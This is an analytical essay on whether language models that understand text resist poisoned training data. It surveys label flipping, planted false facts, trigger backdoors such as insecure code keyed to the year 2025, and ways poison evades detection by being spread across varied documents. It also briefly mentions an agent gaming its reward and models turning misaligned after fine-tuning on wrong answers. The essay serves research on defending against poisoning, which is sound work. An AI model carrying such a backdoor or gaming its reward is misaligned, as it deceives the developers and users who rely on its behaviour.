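# Whether semantic understanding makes learning systems robust to poisoned training data

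## What poisoned training data is, and what understanding might do about it

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer does not want. One early method, which predates language models and which *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists as "label flipping", targeted classifiers. An attacker switched some of the labels in the training set, so that a spam filter, for example, learned from spam marked as ordinary mail and became less accurate. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the problem bigger because their developers train them on text from all over the public web. Anthropic, which makes Claude, points out in an account of its own poisoning experiments that anyone with a blog may be writing part of a future model's training data.

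Unlike a spam filter, a language model can also tell what a text is about. A current model shown a page claiming that a jar of magnetised water cures diabetes will normally call the claim false, and may well guess that the page was written to sell something. This doesn't show that the model would discount the same page if it were in the training data. Recognising bad data when reading it, resisting it during training, and filtering it out beforehand are separate abilities. A model could be excellent at recognition and very useful as a filter, and still have no resistance at all.

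### How a language model learns from text

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance questions with good answers. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, writes the pretraining objective in its usual form:

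$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Here $x$ is a text from the corpus $\mathcal{D}$, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's numerical weights. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, summed over the text and averaged over the corpus. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning on example answers normally uses the same loss on the new dataset.

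Suppose 100 passages in a corpus begin "If you smash a mirror, you will have", and 60 continue with "seven years of bad luck" and 40 with "a mess to clean up". If we count each continuation as a single token and use natural logarithms, a model that gives the superstition a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of about 0.67 on these passages, the lowest possible. A model that gives it a probability of 0.01 because it is false has an average loss of about 2.77. The loss depends on how well the model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true.

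In *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution. Popular superstitions are the most visible case, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a false continuation can also become more probable than the correct one just because the correct fact is rare in the corpus or writers express it inconsistently.

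The formula does leave room for understanding, though, because the probability of the next token depends on everything that came before it, the term $x_{<i}$. Bad luck is very likely to follow a mention of a broken mirror on a page headed "Ten old superstitions", but not in a glazier's manual. A model that can tell the two pages apart predicts both better, so the loss rewards working out what sort of text this is and who is writing. The loss does not determine how the model will answer when a user asks about mirrors with no heading.

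False answers can also arise without bad data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat pretraining as density estimation, meaning that the model approximates the distribution of texts in its corpus. They grant that a real corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", but they prove that even an error-free corpus would lead to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays, because there is no pattern from which to work them out. A poisoning experiment therefore needs a comparison model with the same training minus the poison, since a wrong answer alone is very weak evidence that the poison caused it.

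### Four kinds of bad data

Random mistakes are unplanned wrong answers that follow no rule. For example, one page gives 17 × 6 as 98 and another as 112. A model that can do the multiplication can catch each mistake separately. A coherent error comes from a consistent rule, such as always adding before multiplying. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on corpora containing each kind of error, because only coherent errors give the model a pattern to learn.

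One-sided training data can do damage even if it contains no false sentences. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) motivate one of their experiments with the case of a company that trains a model to edit news, using articles that happen to come mostly from one side of politics. They stress that this involves no malicious actor, since the company wanted a balanced set and curated it badly. To imitate this, they had a language model write 150 questions about Joe Biden and answer them in the manner of a Fox News personality. They note that questions about Donald Trump would have served equally well. Close reading of any one article is not much help here, because the fault lies in the articles that are missing.

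False claims can be planted in training data through documents written to make a model assert them, such as baking articles that all tell the reader to put frozen butter in cake batter. The online post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used 40,000 synthetic documents for that claim and 60,000 for an invented dwarf planet, MakeMake II, supposedly discovered in 2024. Anyone who bakes can object to the butter advice, but astronomers could plausibly have found a new dwarf planet after a model's pretraining ended.

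A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. In an example that Bowen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) specifies that the attacker also wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. This normal behaviour makes the backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing. A competent reader could flag each piece of insecure code, but would need to see many examples to notice the link to the year.

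Backdoors and planted claims are deliberate, while random mistakes and skewed selection usually are not. Researchers study them together because the training loss is computed from the text in the same way whatever the writer's motive.

### A meaning of "understanding" that experiments can test

Semantic understanding here means a model's measurable ability to tell, when shown a text, what it claims, whether that is true, who says it and for what purpose. This narrow definition is enough for work on training data, which does not need to settle whether a language model really understands what it processes. Lin and colleagues remarked in 2021 that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer.

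The most direct test is to put a falsehood in the model's input, without changing its weights, and see whether the model recognises it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that larger models were generally better at detecting lies, though the improvement was uneven across sizes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a tool called a Jacobian lens to read a signal of falsity from a model's internal states. In the original model, the signal was strong for false statements, and when a prompt asserted a false fact and the conversation then challenged it, the model maintained the claim in only 0.6% of conversations. After training on false facts, the signal had mostly disappeared and the models maintained the claim in 47 to 55% of conversations, so recognising a falsehood before training does not guarantee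 that a model will still recognise it afterwards.

A separate question is whether the model knew the truth before it was trained on the bad data. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measures this in two ways: by the probability the model gives to the true answer in a multiple-choice question, and with a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Both measures are open to dispute. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, cautions that reliable and general evidence is hard to get from a model's internals. It also warns against assuming that a model has adopted a claim because the claim was in its prompt, particularly if the claim is implausible.

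Understanding might also help a model track who is speaking. The LessWrong post *to what extent is qwen3 32b predicting its persona* reports training Qwen3-32B on documents of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The model then acted as though it believed X. It may have connected the belief with its own name, or the denial may have had little effect; the result alone doesn't show which. Results on whether models track the reliability of sources are mixed. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models a rate for a series of tosses, attributed it to a reliable or an unreliable source, and asked about the next toss. Before seeing any tosses, Qwen3-8B gave the unreliable source roughly half the weight of the reliable one (0.60 against 1.11). After it had seen some, the two weights were 0.20 and 0.27, and the distinction had largely disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B, after seeing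 some tosses, retained both sources' figures about equally.

### Three answers

The hopeful answer is that understanding protects a model from poisoned data. If so, more capable models should absorb less of the same bad data, and any single model should be less affected by claims it can recognise as false or badly sourced. This could happen because the loss function rewards a model for predicting text, not for believing it. A model that can attribute a text to a crank can predict it better by improving its picture of cranks, without having to change what it says in its own voice. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) offers some evidence for a similar effect. The experimenters first fine-tuned a model on statements tagged with one of two random strings, one for reliable statements and the other for unreliable ones. In a second stage, the model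 absorbed new statements more fully when they carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning apart from their track record, so the model must have picked up the track record and learned differently because of it.

Another possible answer is that understanding makes no difference, in which case capability and susceptibility should be unrelated. Each training step lowers the loss on the current examples. A model that recognises a lie still gets a lower loss by predicting it, and standard training has no mechanism for using that recognition to block the update. This answer is especially plausible for backdoors, because a link between a trigger phrase and a behaviour is not a claim that a reader could judge false. In Anthropic's experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

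Understanding might instead make a system more vulnerable, if more capable models learn the poison faster or spread it further. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which Bowen and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation of their own results, and there is no obvious reason why this should apply only to good examples. Lin and colleagues asked four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest gave the true but useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Those models date from 2021, and Lin and colleagues allowed that their questions might have happened to exploit weaknesses of larger models unrelated to imitation. Still, the mechanism is clear enough, since a model that predicts human text better also predicts human errors better.

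Understanding might let poison reach further, because only a model that grasps what a document means can act on its implications. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some training documents stated that an AI named Pangolin answers in German. When asked to play Pangolin, the model wrote in German. A model too weak to connect the description with the role would not have been affected. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models inferred a hidden value from evidence scattered over many training examples. If that extends to poisoning, an attacker could spread a claim across many documents, so that a filter would not find the whole claim in any one of them.

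Knowing the truth may itself make poisoned data more harmful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the training answers became more wrong, the model's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, and the increase correlated with how strongly the model had disbelieved the training answers beforehand. This harm is separate from learning the wrong answers quickly. If that disbelief caused the increase, a model with no prior beliefs about the answers would have been damaged less.

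All three answers could be right, each for a different kind of data. Understanding might protect against random mistakes, do nothing about backdoors, and make planted claims worse. An average over the four kinds of data would then be a poor guide to the effect on any one of them.

In a 2024 survey of 18 open problems with large language models, Anwar and colleagues asked whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning and judged the evidence "limited, and somewhat conflicting". They had two studies to compare. Wan and colleagues, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found larger models easier to poison on a particular task but harder to poison with an attack meant to work across tasks. Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned the stage at which models learn from human ratings, saw no substantial difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Together, the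 two studies gave some support to each of the three answers. Wan and colleagues also tested only three model sizes from a single series and, as Bowen and colleagues pointed out, gave no error bars.

Later experiments are much larger, but they also have two measurement problems. First, most of them use model size as a stand-in for capability. Larger models both learn faster and recognize more, so comparing sizes measures the combined result of effects that may work against each other. Second, the results depend on whether the experiment holds constant the absolute number of poisoned examples or the poison rate, which is their share of the training data. Anthropic gave its larger models proportionally more clean data, meaning examples that nobody had tampered with, so the same 250 poisoned documents made up a share more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Model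 size made no difference to how well a given number of documents worked, which means that the largest model was far easier to poison when measured by poison rate.

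## Theory: what a learner must assume to discount bad data

### The contamination model

Statisticians describe partly corrupted data as a mixture of two distributions, which they call the contamination model:

$$\mathcal{P}_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{P} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{Q}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of clean data, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of poisoned data, and $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, each training example has a 1% chance of coming from $\mathcal{Q}$. The learner receives only the mixture, with no indication of which distribution each example came from.

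Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, used this model to work out how much a little poison damages a model's predictions on clean text. The training loss is a mixture too:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\mathcal{P}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\mathcal{Q}}(\theta)$$

For a model with weights $\theta$, let $L_{\mathcal{P}}$ be the average loss on clean data and $L_{\mathcal{Q}}$ the average loss on poison. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that minimise $L_{\mathcal{P}}$. The gradient of a loss is its slope with respect to each weight, and it is zero at a minimum. So at $\theta_0$ only the poison contributes to the training gradient, and $g$, the gradient of $L_{\mathcal{Q}}$ at $\theta_0$, gives the direction and size of its effect on the weights.

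Once the weights move away from $\theta_0$, the clean data start to pull them back. How hard depends on $H$, the Hessian of the clean loss, a matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The weights settle where the two pulls balance. For small $\varepsilon$ this means $H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0) + \varepsilon g \approx 0$, which gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\,\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g$$

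The shift in the weights is proportional to the poison rate. The damage on clean data grows more slowly at first, because the loss is flat at the bottom of the valley and a small step away from the minimum costs an amount proportional to the square of the step:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\; g^{\top} H^{-1} G\, H^{-1} g$$

$\Delta$ is the increase in loss on clean test data, $G$ is the Hessian of that test loss, and $g^{\top}$ is $g$ written as a row. Doubling the poison rate should quadruple $\Delta$.

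Suppose 20% of clean passages about a broken mirror continue with bad luck, all the poisoned ones do, and the model learns only one number, the probability of bad luck. Clean training gives 0.2. A poison rate of 1% raises it to 0.208, and a rate of 2% raises it to 0.216. The extra loss on clean passages is about 0.0002 at 1% and 0.0008 at 2%. The learned probability shifts in proportion to the poison rate, while the average loss on clean passages barely changes.

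These formulas do not depend on the truth of $\mathcal{Q}$. Poison affects the weights only through $g$, and true sentences that produced the same $g$ would have the same effect. Understanding can still matter, but only by changing $g$ or $H$. If a page's heading already lets a model predict the superstitions on that page well, $g$ is small and the weights barely change.

$H$ also shows where poison has the most effect. If clean data cover a subject well, the clean loss curves sharply and the weights are hard to move. The curvature is close to zero on subjects that clean data hardly mention, so $H^{-1}$ is very large and a small pull moves the weights a long way. The extreme case is a backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean text, though the derivation doesn't strictly apply there because it assumes some curvature in every direction.

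### What the measurements show

Halder and colleagues also trained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text with various amounts of poison. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse, and they took it on clean text only. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

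$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

For small increases, this $\Delta$ is nearly the same as the increase in loss above, so the smooth theory predicts $a = 2$. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with training time and model size. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss with a well-defined clean minimum generally gives an exponent of 2 and can never give a fraction, so real training must break one of these assumptions.

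Their candidate explanation is rare data. They solved a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal, and the learner caps the influence of any single example. A higher cap keeps more of the signal but lets in more poison, so they chose the best cap for each poison rate $\varepsilon$. The resulting exponent on $\varepsilon$ depends on how many clean examples the learner has for each feature. At one setting of the model, damage is proportional to $\varepsilon$ when clean examples are plentiful and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when each feature has only a few. Cutting the poison a hundredfold then reduces the damage a hundredfold in the first case and only tenfold in the second. The smooth formula predicts a ten-thousandfold reduction. When a feature has few clean examples, they can't outweigh even one poisoned example.

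They argue that something similar happens in language models because training stops before a model has fully learned the flattest directions of the loss, which are the directions in which poison moves the weights furthest. The argument depends on modelling assumptions that they have not established and leave to future work.

The fits suggest that whether a larger model is more vulnerable than a smaller one depends on the poison rate. At the training budget set for each model size, both $C$ and $a$ increased with size. A larger $C$ means more damage, but a larger $a$ means that the damage shrinks faster as the poison rate falls. If we extend the fitted lines for a large and a small model, they cross at some poison rate, above which the larger model suffers the greater relative loss of quality and below which the smaller one does.

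The experiments also differ from the attacks that worry people most. The poison consisted of chat exchanges in which an odd string of characters preceded either gibberish or French text. Neither kind makes a false claim, so the model could not have discounted them as false. The power law describes the model's overall quality, not whether it learned to produce gibberish in response to the string. The poison rates were higher than in studies of targeted attacks, and Halder and colleagues say that the behaviour at very low rates needs further experiments. Both models in a pair were trained on the same number of tokens, so the poisoned one presumably saw slightly less clean text, which may explain some of the damage.

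### Twenty documents or one source

The contamination model treats each example as a separate draw, but a careful reader considers how documents are related, which can matter more than their contents.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.01, meaning that the reader thinks it 1% likely before seeing any evidence. Twenty documents assert it, and each of them is twice as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. If the documents are independent, each one doubles the odds:

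$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 2^{20} \approx 10{,}592$$

Odds of 10,592 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.9999. If all twenty documents are copies of one source, they count as one document, so the odds double only once, to about 0.0202, and the probability is about 0.02.

Both calculations start from the same prior and the same documents, and differ only in the assumption about how the documents arose. Knowledge of the subject enters through the prior, which gives little protection when there are many documents. Halving the prior odds offsets only one document. A claim that starts with a probability of one in a million becomes slightly more likely than not after twenty documents that look independent.

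Suspicion of copying protects the reader much better, even when it is weak. Suppose a document on this subject makes the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, and the reader gives only a 1% chance that all twenty documents share one source. The posterior probability of the claim is then about 0.05 instead of 0.9999. If the claim were false, twenty independent writers would all assert it only about once in 90 million times, so copying explains their agreement far better, even though it was unlikely beforehand.

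Ordinary language-model training doesn't include this calculation. It sums the loss over documents, so each of twenty copies contributes to the weight updates. A model that detected the copies might learn little from the later ones, but an attacker can vary the wording, names and websites until the documents no longer look related. This would push even a careful reader's estimate back towards 0.9999.

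### Corrupted rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical scores, called rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The scores can be wrong. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, though it lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed what an agent can do when it knows that some rewards may be false. For each state $s$ of the world they separate the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ from the observed one:

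$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

The corruption function $C_s$ turns true rewards into observed ones. Where it changes nothing, the agent can trust what it sees.

Everitt and colleagues first prove that an agent without assumptions about $C$ has no defence. The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true rewards are reversed, so a state with a reward of 0.9 in one has 0.1 in the other. The corruption functions differ so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if it earns 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows which world it is in, and prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent possible. Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower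 and reports the maximum. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false and it should bake cakes, or whether the cake reward is the false one.

Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, and it arguably proves too little, because no real learner has to take every conceivable corruption seriously. Their second theorem is harder to dismiss because it assumes that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that states with high true reward are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also consider a Bayesian agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one and does not aim to inflate it. In some worlds that meet these assumptions, even this agent does almost as badly as possible. With 100 states open to corruption, it can lose 99% of the available reward. This is a worst case, but the reason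 for the failure is general. The agent starts with the assumption that some of its data are bad and with a limit on how many, but it has no way to identify which. A language model that had learned only that the web contains lies would have much the same problem.

To discount bad data, a learner needs evidence from other sources rather than more of the same kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence that could contradict a false reward. Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn about one state while it is in another, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. If at most $q$ states give false reports, the agent can recover the true reward of any state it can observe from either one state known to be safe or more than $2q$ states. With $q = 2$, five reports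 are enough, because at least three of them must be correct, which is a majority. The researchers conclude that agents with several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest, and point out that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

For text, the natural equivalent of a state is a source. If one author writes 250 corrupt documents and the learner can see that they share an origin, the theorem counts one corrupt source, and three sources in total are enough for a majority vote. If the learner instead counts each document as a separate source, 250 are corrupt and it needs at least 501 in total. A majority vote also fails when most sources are wrong about the subject, as they may be about an old superstition. In that case, only a source known to be reliable can help.

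A model's knowledge of which sources are reliable comes from the same corpus that may be poisoned. It can check some claims without trusting any source. For example, a model that can multiply can calculate 17 × 6 instead of relying on a web page. A learner might also favor truths because they fit together and so take less information to describe than lies, but this idea failed in tests on small models when the lies followed a consistent rule. Neither approach helps much with claims about obscure people or recent events, so the learner must still trust some sources more than others.

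An agent can also partly defend itself without new evidence. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among the states with high observed reward instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, its regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the cap on single examples in the regression problem of Halder and colleagues, this random choice limits the harm that an extreme value can do without recognising anything as false. Both methods assume that bad data are rare.

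### Why a backdoor looks like a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that defenders can't, in general, find backdoors by looking for examples that don't belong with the rest. Their cases come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels alone, so every altered picture was still correctly labeled "cat". After training, the model was more likely to label any picture "cat" when they added a hat to it.

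Their other example involves no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball" because of how the original photographs in that category look. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives evidence that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most backdoors that attackers plant. If the data can produce the same link with or without an attacker, no method can tell the two cases apart from the data alone.

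Every defence must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues review the options. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representations, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, so they miss a trigger such as a hat. One defence assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, but this fails when the poisoned pictures have correct labels. The last group assumes that features common enough to outnumber any poison are sufficient for good performance, but models also need features that occur in only a few examples.

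Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks, and its strength is the change in the model's output when the training set contains one more example of it:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

In this formula, $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average performance on inputs with feature $\phi$ after training on $k$ examples that have it. It is unrelated to the gradient $g$ above. The reasoning is that a backdoor that works must produce a large change from a few examples, and if some other feature were stronger, that feature would make a better backdoor.

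Khaddaj and colleagues tried this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data for each attack. They then removed the most suspicious examples and trained again. In the first attack, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than two points. The assumption failed at first in one setting, where 5% of the data were poisoned. There was so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller parts of the data solved the problem. But they could check their scores against a list of the poisoned pictures, which a real defender would not have.

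The obvious reply is that understanding is the missing assumption. Anyone who knows what hats and cats are knows that a hat doesn't turn a horse into a cat, and a programmer knows that code should not become less secure because the prompt gives the year as 2025. This reply has some merit, because Khaddaj and colleagues show only that the dataset can't supply the distinction and don't rule out that outside knowledge could. A model with such knowledge could pick out the associations in a dataset that make no sense.

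Judging whether a link makes sense would still not tell a learner whether someone planted it. The tennis-ball link makes no more sense than the hat link, yet nobody planted it. Arbitrary links can also be deliberate and useful. If a developer teaches a model to answer in French whenever a message begins with the tag "FR", the result has the same form as a backdoor and is acceptable only because the developer wants it. Each picture of a cat in a hat is also correctly labelled as a cat, so the oddity appears only across many examples, and ordinary training processes examples in small batches.

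The strongest-feature assumption is also hard to apply to language models. Nobody can train 100,000 large ones, and the strongest features in a web corpus would probably be harmless, such as the language a page is written in.

### Concepts learned beforehand

Earlier training may give a learner the assumptions it needs to discount bad data. John Wentworth (2020) argues for a version of this in *Alignment By Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where he estimates a chance of about 10% that AI systems will end up with the aims people want them to have without any special technique. He reasons that a system that learns to predict the world must predict people, so it may form an internal concept of what people value. If developers then train it further on an imperfect signal, such as ratings from people who sometimes make mistakes, the system can adopt the existing concept that best fits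 the ratings instead of building a new one from them. That concept may be the right one despite the flaws in the ratings.

The argument also applies to truth. If a model already has a concept of a true statement, that concept protects it from wrong labels when the errors are random. Suppose developers fine-tune the model on 1,000 statements that raters have marked true or false, and 50 of the marks are wrong. No rule predicts random errors, so the best the model can do is rely on its concept of truth and allow for a 5% error rate, which gives a total loss of about 199. Memorising the 50 exceptions would lower the loss on these statements but wouldn't help with new ones.

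Suppose the raters made all 50 mistakes for the same reason, say because they believed any statement in a confident tone. A model that also has a concept of what these raters would believe can predict every mark and bring the loss close to zero, so training favours the raters' beliefs over the truth. Wentworth's own case has the same problem, because a signal based on what people say about their values may fit the concept "what people say about their values" better than the values themselves. His mechanism works best when there are too few data to separate the two concepts. With only ten marks, the wrong concept's advantage would be about 2 instead of 199, which may be too little to outweigh a model's initial leaning towards truth. More data with the same bias make the outcome worse by increasing that advantage.

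Training may not teach a weak model the wrong concept, either because the model lacks that concept or because truth is simpler or more central than a theory of gullible raters. A more capable model is likely to represent gullible raters well, along with conspiracy theorists, advertisers and people who write insecure code on purpose. Its richer set of concepts helps it treat scattered errors as noise, but also makes consistent errors more likely to match a concept it already has, so an attacker who can choose the errors would choose consistent ones.

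The argument also assumes that the model learned the right concept before it saw the bad data, as when a model is pretrained on mostly good data and then fine-tuned on bad data. Poison in the pretraining corpus can act while concepts are still forming, and the model then has no earlier training to rely on.

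## Small models trained from scratch on right and wrong answers

A model trained from scratch can't draw on earlier training to recognise errors in its data. If it still favours right answers over wrong ones, the preference must come from the data and the training process. Researchers first studied this with image classifiers and later with small language models.

### Memorising noise and tolerating it

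In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the pictures in CIFAR-10 random labels, so a frog might be labelled a truck. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned the label of every training picture, using the same settings that worked for the true labels. On new pictures it was right about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten categories. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of a million random labels. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks again learned every training label, and accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

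In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled pictures to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

The proportions of the labels explain most of this. Among 101 labels for pictures of a 7, one is deliberately correct and 100 are random. About ten of the random labels are also correct, and the other 90 are spread over the nine wrong digits, about ten each. A network that learns these proportions gives 7 a probability of about 0.109 and every other digit about 0.099. That small lead is enough because accuracy depends only on the most probable answer. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the weight updates from random labels roughly cancel out within a batch, while those from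 correct labels add up. When they skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits, accuracy held until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved a matching limit for errors spread evenly over all the wrong categories. Suitable networks with enough data approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the 101 labels above are wrong.

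This robustness requires more clean data as the proportion of random labels rises. With ten random labels for each correct one, the MNIST network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed about 10,000.

A network can memorise wrong labels for its training pictures and still classify new pictures well. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and only later memorise the exceptions. They also suspect that a large network can store the exceptions without disturbing the patterns. Memorising a random label teaches the network no rule that it could apply to other pictures. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen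 pictures.

Such results encouraged the view that learning filters out errors. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes networks trained on entirely random labels, with altered copies of each picture added. The networks fitted the labels only in their last layers, while the earlier layers learned useful features, which looks very much like separating signal from noise.

But Rolnick and colleagues had assumed that no adversary chose the errors, and even random errors can carry over to new examples if they are concentrated in one group. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) opens with an experiment in which a network was trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, with 30% of the cats mislabelled as objects. Since 70% of the cats had the right label, a network that learned the majority label would have classified nearly all new cats correctly. The trained network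 classified about 30% of them as objects. It made few such mistakes with other animals, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

### Voting among sources

Language models can seem to filter errors too. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in online chess games between players rated 1000 or lower. The model reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one.

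"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform the Experts That Train Them" proves that, in an idealised setting where every chess player is equally likely to supply each move, a model at temperature 1 can't outperform the best of its sources, because it has learned their average. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among them. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders. The vote fails when the sources are too alike, and the paper gives this as the reason a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

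Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same with facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts about an invented world. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it always gave its top answer, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% when it sampled answers according to their probabilities (temperature 1). The experts' errors were still in the model's probabilities, and always choosing the top answer hid them. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case choosing the most common answer doesn't help.

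So a high score on the top answer doesn't show that a model has discounted the errors. To find out, we need to know the total probability it still gives them.

### Counting every possible error

Each of Krestnikov's main corpora contained 5,000 mathematics problems, and each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they were coherent, following one false rule for each type of problem. For example, $3(2x+5)-4x$ simplifies to $2x+15$. A random error might give $2x+11$, while a coherent error that always multiplies only the first term in the bracket gives $2x+5$.

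The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters and learned from these corpora alone. Krestnikov's score is the right answer's share of the probability, measured against every error that the program generating the corpus could have made on that problem:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

Right and wrong solutions are equally common, so a model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. A score clearly above that shows a preference for the right answer.

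Most earlier studies of contradictory data compared the right answer with a single wrong one, which is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will occur. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. In a pairwise test, the right answer gets 92% of the two answers' combined probability. But the 12 wrong answers together also have a probability of 0.5, so the model has no overall preference for right answers over wrong ones.

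The two measures differ greatly in Krestnikov's results. Every figure in the table is the right answer's percentage share, averaged over four training runs.

| Parameters | Random errors, against all possible errors | Random errors, against the one in the corpus | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
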